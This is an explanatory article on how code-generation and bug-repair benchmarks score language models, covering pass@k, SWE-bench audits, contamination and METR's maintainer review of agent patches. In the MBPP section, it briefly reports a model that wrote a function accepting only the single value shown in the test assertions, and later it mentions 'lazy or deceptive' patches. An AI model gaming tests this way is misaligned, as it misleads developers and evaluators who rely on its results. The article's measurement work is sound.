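# What code-generation benchmarks leave out: debugging, refactoring and maintenance

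## How code-writing benchmarks score a model, and what other work developers do

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic check on the answers. Researchers give each task to a language model, run the program it writes, and report the share of tasks for which the program passes the check. The best-known benchmarks contain only from-scratch tasks, in which the model gets a description and writes new code. Professional developers also write new code, but they spend much of their time on code that already exists. They look for the causes of faults, restructure code that has become hard to change, and keep programs working as users ask for more features. Many benchmarks for these activities date from 2025 and 2026. They help assess whether a system that writes correct functions, or repairs one isolated bug, can also maintain software, which scores for new code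 do not measure.

### From a description to a tested function

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the HumanEval benchmark together with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code. HumanEval has 164 short problems. For each one, the model receives the first line of a Python function, which gives its name and inputs, and a docstring (a comment that describes what the function should do). The model writes the body. A script then runs the function against unit tests, which call it with chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. The model is not given these tests, and its answer must pass all of them to count as correct.

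Earlier researchers often scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution. Chen and colleagues rejected that method because two programs can look different and behave identically, and in their data wrong programs often had higher similarity scores than right ones. They also wrote all the problems by hand, because Codex had been trained on a large fraction of GitHub, the main public host of source code, where people post solutions to many published exercises. When benchmark tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination.

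A month later, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) at Google published Mostly Basic Programming Problems, or MBPP, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Crowd workers wrote its 974 tasks, which are typically one sentence long and each come with a solution and three assertions (one-line tests). The median solution has five lines. In the original set-up, the prompt includes all three assertions later used to test the model's code. One task was to write a function that recognises Woodall numbers, a particular sequence of integers. The model's function accepted only 383, the one positive example in the assertions.

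Such cheating was rare, and a model that saw one assertion solved only three fewer problems than a model that saw all three assertions. Weak tests inflated scores more. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 tasks, the number with a working solution fell from 33 to 29, so about 12% of the tasks they had counted as solved were not. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in HumanEval. With many more tests per problem, single-try scores dropped by up to 19.3%.

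The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the tests. MBPP's assertions call the function by name, so a correct function under another name fails. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a Qwen model solved 12.45% of the problems within 128 tries when the prompts left out the function's name and 79.38% when they included it.

To avoid contamination, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests and records the date of each, so that an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, did markedly worse on LeetCode problems newer than their cutoff or release dates, which suggests that they had seen some of the older ones. By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems with about 17 tests each. The benchmark also includes a self-repair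 task, in which the model receives its own failed program with an error message or a failing test and writes a new version. This is close to debugging, although the model has only just written the program and nobody depends on it yet.

All three benchmarks are no longer useful for comparing the leading models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, at 90.52% as of September 1, 2026. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks on new models, has retired this one because scores have saturated, and it describes many models as near-perfect on HumanEval. Small differences between the top scores mean little. Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 91.7%, while Vals AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 86.41%. The difference between those two scores is larger than the difference between first and 23rd place in Vals AI's ranking.

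Contamination is now a problem as well. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, treats LiveCodeBench and the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests as "legacy anchors", useful mainly for comparison with earlier work. The newest problems in LiveCodeBench's latest version date from April 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff may have trained on any of them.

### How pass@k works

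A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its score depends on how many attempts it is allowed. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers passes all the tests.

To estimate it for one problem, Chen and colleagues generate n answers, where n is at least k, count the c answers that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

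Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers, drawn at random from the n without putting any back, all come from the n−c failures. Subtracting it from one gives the probability of drawing at least one success. The benchmark score is the average of this probability over all problems.

Suppose a model writes ten answers and three pass. For k = 1, the fraction of draws that contain only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only failures. That fraction is about 0.08, so pass@5 is about 0.92. Pass@8 is exactly 1, because only seven answers failed. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler estimate 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which uses the observed success rate and gives 0.83 for pass@5, is biased.

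The same ten answers can therefore give a score of 30% or 92%, depending on how many samples are allowed per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Chen and colleagues point out that reaching the higher score requires an oracle, someone who already has the tests and uses them to pick the right sample. They measured the effect of this selection with Codex-S, a version further trained on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, 77.5% when the tests selected the best of a hundred, and 44.5% when the selection was based on the model's own confidence. A developer repairing a fault seldom has a complete set of tests for the repaired program, so pass@1, the one-sample score, is usually the more relevant figure.

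The choice of k now matters less for strong models, at least on some tasks. In *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (2026), a study of code for quantum computers, the strongest models gained at most about 6 percentage points between pass@1 and pass@5, while models specially trained for quantum code gained up to 38.

### One small program, four kinds of work

A shop needs a function for its invoices. The description reads: "Return the price of an order in cents. Members get 10% off orders of 100 euros or more." A developer writes this:

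```python
def invoice_total(items, member):
    total = 0
    for price, quantity in items:
        total = total + price * quantity
    if member and total > 10000:
        total = total - total // 10
    return total
```

A developer writing this code from scratch has a lot of freedom. For instance, the description does not specify how to round the discount, so any reasonable choice would do. Once the shop has sent out invoices, the developer no longer has that freedom.

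**Debugging** means finding the cause of wrong behaviour in existing code and correcting it. Suppose a member complains that an order of exactly 100 euros did not get a discount. The developer first has to find the lines that cause the problem, which is called fault localization. Here the fault is the comparison in the fifth line, where `>` should be `>=`. The patch, the set of edits to the existing code, adds one character.

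A model could instead rewrite the function from scratch and compute the member price as `total * 9 // 10`. This would resolve the complaint and pass a test for the 100-euro order, but an order of 100.05 euros would now cost a member 90.04 euros instead of 90.05. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. A colleague can approve a one-character patch at a glance, but would have to review a new function in full and could easily miss the one-cent difference.

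**Refactoring** means changing the structure of code while keeping its external behaviour the same. Suppose that the shop's page for price quotes contains its own copy of the discount rule. The developer moves the rule into a separate function that both places can call:

```python
def member_discount(total):
    return total // 10 if total >= 10000 else 0

def invoice_total(items, member):
    total = sum(price * quantity for price, quantity in items)
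    if member:
        total = total - member_discount(total)
    return total
```

When a developer refactors code that prices orders, every order must cost the same as before. This makes refactoring awkward to score with HumanEval's method, because a model that left the code untouched would pass every test of behaviour. The benefit of refactoring comes when developers make later changes. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes refactoring as a key way to manage technical debt, which is the extra work that a change that works today creates for later changes.

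**Extending** the program means accounting for the function's callers, the other code that uses it. If the shop introduces vouchers, `invoice_total` needs a third input. Existing callers supply only two, so they all crash unless the new input has a default value, such as `voucher=0`. The new code must also follow the project's conventions. This shop counts money in whole cents, so a voucher entered as `5.00` euros would be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Writing `max(0, total - voucher)` to prevent negative bills would reduce every refund to zero if the shop records returned goods as negative quantities.

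**Maintenance** is all work on software after it is first written, including fixes, extensions, upgrades and refactoring. *Software Maintenance*, a chapter of the SWEBOK guide to software engineering, explains that it is unavoidable because defects come to light, operating environments change, and users want new things. The work extends beyond editing the program to writing tests, responding to a reviewer's comments and following a project's style rules (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, *OmniCode*, 2026).

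Benchmarks built on whole code repositories can catch some regressions. Besides fail-to-pass tests, which must start to succeed after a change, they run pass-to-pass tests, which succeeded before the change and must still succeed. In the shop's case, these would catch a change that broke refunds only if somebody had already written a test for refunds.

### How much of the work is maintenance

Writers on software often put maintenance at 60 to 80% of its total cost. IEEE's *Software maintenance* presents that range as a consistent finding of studies. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the range to argue for maintenance benchmarks, and cites the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays by Fred Brooks, as its source. The surveys are older than that edition, and their results are less uniform.

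The best-known estimates of how much work goes into maintenance date from the late 1970s. For *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, Lientz, Swanson and Tompkins (1978) sent a questionnaire to 120 organisations and received 69 replies. Their abstract mentions figures as high as 75 to 80%, but calls them "rough estimates". A later survey of 487 organisations found that staff spent half their time on maintenance on average, according to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*. Both figures depend on what people reported. Lientz (1979) explains in *Annual Report* that the questionnaire asked managers about the extent of maintenance, so programmers' work was not timed.

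A decade later, the consultancy Butler Cox (1988) ran its own survey and found maintenance shares from 5% to 90%, with an average of about 40%. It attributed the spread to differing definitions. Some companies counted adapting an existing system as maintenance, others counted it as new development, and some counted it as a new system only if it took more than six person-months. Krogstie, Jahr and Sjøberg (2006), in *A longitudinal study of development and maintenance in Norway*, count all work on a system as maintenance once it is in production. Two firms with identical workloads could therefore report very different shares if they used different definitions.

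Around half is a fair reading of the surveys, and 80% is at the top of the range. All of these figures describe organisations from long before coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools for reading files, editing them and executing commands. The figures therefore don't measure how these agents have changed the balance.

The makeup of maintenance may matter more for benchmarks than its total share. Heller, Offutt and colleagues (2003) cite the breakdown from the 1978 survey, in which 17.4% of maintenance effort was corrective (repairing faults), 18.2% was adaptive (keeping a system usable when its surroundings change) and 60.3% was perfective (enhancements, better documentation and more efficient code), with 4.1% left over. If that split is even roughly right, a benchmark that consists only of bug fixes covers less than a fifth of maintenance. But the split also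 comes from survey answers, and Heller and colleagues contrast it with data on actual changes to a commercial product, the Linux kernel and the GCC compiler. Butler Cox calls adaptive work by far the largest category, so the labels probably mean different things in different surveys.

### Three meanings of "single attempt"

Chen, Xu and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks as snapshots, in which the model receives one complete requirement and produces a one-shot solution. A "single attempt" can mean that the model gets one try, that it receives the full requirement at the start, or that nobody changes the code afterward. A benchmark can drop one of these conditions and keep the others, for example by letting a coding agent run the tests dozens of times.

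The model submits its code without running it and gets no chance to revise it, so it can't fix a crash. The score can therefore understate how well the model would do in practice, where developers and agents run what they write. On MBPP tasks, Austin and colleagues raised the success rate from 30% to 65% by letting a person give short hints over four turns of dialogue. Raising k in pass@k does not replace this feedback, because the samples are independent and the model can't use one failed attempt to improve the next.

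Giving the model a complete specification at the start can make a score too high, because working out what the user wants is part of the job. The member who complained about the missing discount did not mention the rounding rule or the other code that calls the function. Clearer descriptions help models considerably. When Austin and colleagues had 100 MBPP tasks checked and, where necessary, edited, the share their largest model solved rose from 63% to 79%. A score can also be too low if a description accidentally omits something the tests require, as with the function names in MBPP.

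Code-writing benchmarks don't set a later task that builds on the model's answer. A fix that hard-codes one case can pass the same tests as a fix that handles the general problem. Scores can therefore be too high for a model whose code works but is hard to change, and too low for one that writes cleanly structured code. In the shop's program, pasting the discount rule into a third place would pass every test, but someone would have to find all three copies when the shop raises the threshold to 120 euros.

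## SWE-bench Verified: repairing real bugs, and what audits found

Since 2023, researchers have also tested models on repairs to existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) took its tasks from GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a developer submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. A merged pull request therefore supplies most of what a benchmark needs: a description of a problem, the code before the fix, and a solution the maintainers accepted.

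### From an issue to a verdict

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, because a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test for it. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept the 2,294 tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test, meaning a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works.

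One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user reported that Django accepts usernames that end in a line break. Django checks each username against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which is meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. But in Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so Django accepts the line break too. The pattern occurs in two places, one for plain English characters and one for international ones. The reference patch, the fix made by Django's developers, replaces `$` with `\Z` in both.

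A model attempting this task receives the issue and the old version of Django, but not the tests or the reference patch. It has to find the two patterns and submit its own patch. A script then applies the patch and runs the tests. To detect this fault, a fail-to-pass test has to submit a username ending in a line break and require Django to reject it. The pass-to-pass tests guard against side effects. For example, a new pattern that accidentally left out the dot would reject the line break but also reject every username containing a dot.

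A patch succeeds only if it passes every test of both kinds, so a partial fix counts as a failure (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026). The benchmark score is the resolve rate, the share of tasks with a successful patch.

SWE-bench tests debugging in existing code, unlike HumanEval, MBPP and similar older benchmarks, which ignore repair. Models also have to locate the fault, since the average project has 438,000 lines of code and the average reference patch adds or removes about 33.

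Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose which files it saw. It resolved 4.8% when it received the files that the reference patch edits, and 5.9% when it saw only the code near the edited lines. Finding the right place was clearly part of the difficulty, but Claude 2 still failed about 94% of the tasks when it hardly had to search.

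### What the tasks leave out

Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It published the 500 that passed as a new benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). AI companies soon made scores on this version a standard part of their model announcements.

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are small. According to Shi and colleagues, the reference patch changes a single file in 86% of them. All the tasks are in Python and come from the same 12 projects. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects partly because these tend to be better maintained and tested, so a model works in code that experienced people have looked after and never in code that it wrote itself.

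As with the code-writing benchmarks, no later task builds on a model's patch, because each task starts from the developers' version of the project. A patch that left Django's faulty pattern alone and added a separate check for line breaks in both places would count as much as the reference patch. The resolve rate also doesn't measure whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, a question the research organisation METR has examined separately.

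### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

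The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of all tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for functions missing from the description. The other 5.1% had various problems.

OpenAI found flaws in nearly 60% of the tasks it reviewed, which people often misreport as nearly 60% of the whole benchmark. It reviewed only 27.6% of the benchmark, choosing tasks that o3 often failed. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not review the other 362. The reviewers were also less likely to find tests too weak to catch a wrong patch, because o3 would usually have passed tasks with such tests, which would have kept them out of the sample.

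A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram-drawing tool to use type hints, which are notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If a model adds the feature correctly but gives the function another name, the test file crashes on its first lines and the model fails. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes an automatic method for building such benchmarks, recommends leaving out tasks whose tests can't run before the fix, because these tasks can underestimate a model's ability.

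The example of a test that is too wide comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only the last. Models often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

The audit also looked for contamination, since both the tasks and the developers' solutions are public. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a new Django parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a remark that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

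OpenAI then tested for contamination more systematically. For each Verified task, it gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference patch, and had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). GPT-5 had 15 turns to elicit memorized details from each model and could change its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

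All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini received only the identifier of the Django username task and returned the correct change to both patterns. Claude quoted a code comment that a patch for the astronomy library Astropy had removed. GPT-5.2 received a fragment of another Django issue, about needless database queries at login, and reproduced the two lines that fix it.

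OpenAI describes that last answer as the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines before the code that looks for the username under other field names, whereas the developers put them after it. The model evidently remembered the fix, but copying its answer would have caused a regression, because the lines would refuse a login that uses, for example, an email address as the username.

These examples prove exposure, but they do not show how much it raised the scores. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could recall, and a questioner who has the solution may prompt a model to recall details it would not use in a normal attempt. In the original SWE-bench experiments, most models did about equally well on tasks from before and after 2023, but they failed nearly all of them, so the result is weak evidence that exposure has little effect on current models' scores.

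OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points to a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better. This possible motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, although OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones.

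### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. According to Scale Labs, the 731 public tasks come only from projects with strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. Scale expects these licences to deter companies from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code, which models are much less likely to have seen.

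Models at first scored much lower on the new tasks. In Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 led the public set with 23.3%, while most top models scored over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on the public set was 80.3%.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well, and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways:

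- **By agents, with a human decision at the end.** Coding agents examined each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a developer could infer from the project's conventions. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
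- **By software engineers.** Five engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of the whole public set being broken, whereas the "nearly 60%" for Verified was not a share of the whole set. The 30% could still be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole set in which 15 to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is a narrower category than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

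OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types. The first two are its new names for narrow and wide tests.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require implementation details that the description does not state | Too low |
| Underspecified prompts | The description omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer | Too low |
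| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of the requested change, so incomplete fixes pass | Too high |
| Misleading prompts | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

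### Why the errors don't add up to a simple correction

Overly strict tests make models' scores too low, while weak tests and contamination make them too high. The best evidence on the size of these errors concerns SWE-bench Verified.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check, from each task's description and tests, whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. On tasks already classified from earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks. Pro had the higher rate even though its descriptions include extra requirements and interface details, which should leave less to guess.

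One flagged task is to stop Django's date selector from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the selector to return "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the excessive requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions to Verified, and 61% passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each submission's total, or up to 12 percentage points. Some of these patches are probably still wrong, because when they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the patches that had failed those tests also passed.

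They cite SWE-ABS for the opposite error, where tests accept incorrect patches. This project wrote stronger tests for Verified, which rejected about 20% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 submissions and changed every submission's rank.

The two results can be roughly compared by converting both to numbers of tasks. The top submissions in Aggarwal and Hu's study resolved about 373 of the 500 tasks on average. Removing a fifth of those would subtract about 75 tasks, and loosening the strict tests would add back 33 to 60, so the reported average would be slightly too high. But the two corrections come from different methods, and the stronger tests could be too strict in places, so even the direction of the net error is uncertain and can differ between models.

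Contamination complicates this because it helps most where the tests are unfair. A model that solves the `edit_only` task from the description alone will probably fail the tests, while one that has memorized Django's release notes can pass and rank higher because it has already seen the answer.

The highest scores on Verified are hard to explain without something of this kind. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 84%. In June 2026 R&D World (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, so Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the flawed tasks. Some of these passes could come from memory. Models may also make the same choices as the original developers, as nearly all the top submissions did on the four sound tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges wrongly flagged.

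### Current standing and the call for an audit trail

Neither benchmark now reliably separates the leading models. The research organisation Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page for the benchmark but still runs 484 of the tasks.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro depend heavily on who runs the test. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* page for November 2026 gives two rankings of the public set. In one, Scale runs every model in the same scaffold, the software that supplies the tools and the loop. Muse Spark 1.1 leads that ranking with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%, and their margins of error overlap. The other ranks scores that developers report for their own models, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 89.9%. The two rankings cover different models in different set-ups, so the 28-point gap between their leaders can't be attributed to any one cause. Access to existing fixes can account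 for part of such differences. Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the company Cursor blocked the projects' later history and restricted internet access.

AI companies know about these problems and continue to publish the scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 marks its Pro score with a warning about memorization, and that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar footnote. He proposes a rule for the whole field, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a ranking would also have to publish

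- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what checks for leaked solutions took place
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't inspect. OpenAI's audits would not meet it, because the company published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't exclude the tasks it considers broken and recalculate old scores. A second score would be especially useful to a buyer, who could see whether a model keeps its lead when the doubtful tasks are removed. It would not fix contamination, because the solution to a sound task can also leak.

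Some newer benchmarks include such checks from the start. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for real projects, which is close to what OpenAI had asked for in July. Nearly half of the tasks come with extra patches, some correct but unusual and others lazy or deceptive, which the grader must classify correctly before the task is released. This checks whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. Pigott keeps 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The median reference solution changes 471 lines, far more than a typical SWE-bench fix, but each task is still a single request that starts from a fixed version of other people's code.

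## METR's review: would maintainers accept patches that pass the tests?

METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The estimate comes from a study it published in March 2026, in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches for the benchmark.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

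METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a tool for running tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Models resolved these 95 tasks at about the same rate as the whole benchmark, so the sample was not unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from earlier runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. The maintainers then accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would in normal work. If they requested changes, they gave the main reason. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how close each patch was to one they would merge.

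The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 reference patches by the original developers. They knew that some submissions came from people, but not which ones. They may have guessed some by recognising an old fix or a style typical of AI.

METR made the review somewhat easier for the agents. It removed debugging files they left behind and told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been prompted to write proper ones.

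### The 68% baseline and the gap

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. Most of the rejected patches probably needed only small changes, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

If maintainers reject a third of good human patches, a raw acceptance rate makes the models look worse than they are. METR therefore divides each model's rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human patches. If maintainers approve a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because every reference patch passes the tests.

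After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The raw gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and won approval on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, the maintainers rejected about 61% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human ones. The adjusted rejection rate for the AI patches is about 42%, somewhat below the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

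The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because it is calculated as if the 68% baseline were exact. With only 47 reference patches, the baseline could easily be 13 points higher or lower, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. If some maintainers recognised old fixes and accepted them for that reason, the baseline is too high and the true gap is smaller.

METR also assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. It checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests. But these patches were not a random sample, and Aggarwal and Hu's regrading suggests that many more valid fixes fail because the tests are too strict. That would also make the true gap smaller than the measured one.

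### What the maintainers objected to

The review form offered three reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Code quality.** The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards. In the invoice program, an example would be pasting in a third copy of the discount rule.
- **Breaking other code.** The patch solves the issue but damages something else, as when a new voucher input makes existing callers crash.
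- **Core functionality.** The patch has bugs or doesn't resolve the issue.

A patch with bugs can pass weak tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such functional errors.

The reasons for failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional errors in its passing patches. Maintainers approved Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, although many more of Opus 4's failures involved only code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. This last difference barely shows in the resolve rate, since 63 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches and 61 of GPT-5's passed the tests.

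Even when METR counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores, so strictness about small details does not explain the gap.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. These figures are rough because METR had to extrapolate from benchmark tasks that were mostly of similar length.

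### One attempt and no review comments

The agents submitted one patch per task and received no comments on it, whereas human contributors usually get a chance to revise. OpenAI notes that pull requests in open-source projects often develop through long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of GitHub pull requests, found that only 58.5% of the human ones were merged without revision. Many reference patches had therefore already been revised, unlike the agents' patches.

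For this reason, METR claims only that a resolve rate of 60% does not mean that an agent can handle 60% of a project's issues without further help. It does not claim that the models are unable to write acceptable patches, or that the study compares them with people under equal conditions. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality, and it still considers benchmarks useful evidence for comparing models.

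We don't yet know how much review comments would help. *SWE-Review* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which an AI agent reviews a patch and a model revises it in response. Repeated revision raised the resolve rate 3.7 times as much as generating new patches independently. But strong models may benefit little. LegoFactory (2026) reports that feedback raised the resolve rate of GLM-5, the strongest model whose patches were reviewed, by only 0.4 percentage points, because its mistakes were subtle and hard to catch. Both results are based on passing tests, so they don't show whether a maintainer would accept the revised patches.

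In real projects, agents often get no feedback either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a finding that most rejected agent pull requests were closed without any inline review comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human code. Review comments may close part of the gap, but they take up maintainers' time.

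*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares about 2,000 agent and human pull requests in five projects from the first half of 2025. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Among pull requests that a reviewer had approved, the rates were almost the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Without approval, they were 12% and 61%. These figures don't show whether the agents wrote worse code or maintainers trusted known contributors more, a question that blind review helps to answer.

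### Why the finding of slower progress is weak

METR also asked whether the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. It drew a straight line through each set of five scores, ordered by release date. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

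The result also depends on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference in growth rate shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference was over 20 points in Sphinx and pytest, but in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. METR calls this weak evidence. The gap between the scores themselves is much more robust, since it appeared in all three projects.

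The Decoder also reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, thinks even a tenfold gap closes quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months. This assumes that the quality that maintainers look for improves at a similar pace, and results from five models are not enough to confirm or rule that out.

### Old issues, small patches and newer models

The review differed from normal work in that the issues were old and the maintainers had no continuous integration, which automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR told them only that the patches had passed an automated grader. The tasks were also small, with reference patches of about 17 changed lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. All the patches came from a single scaffold.

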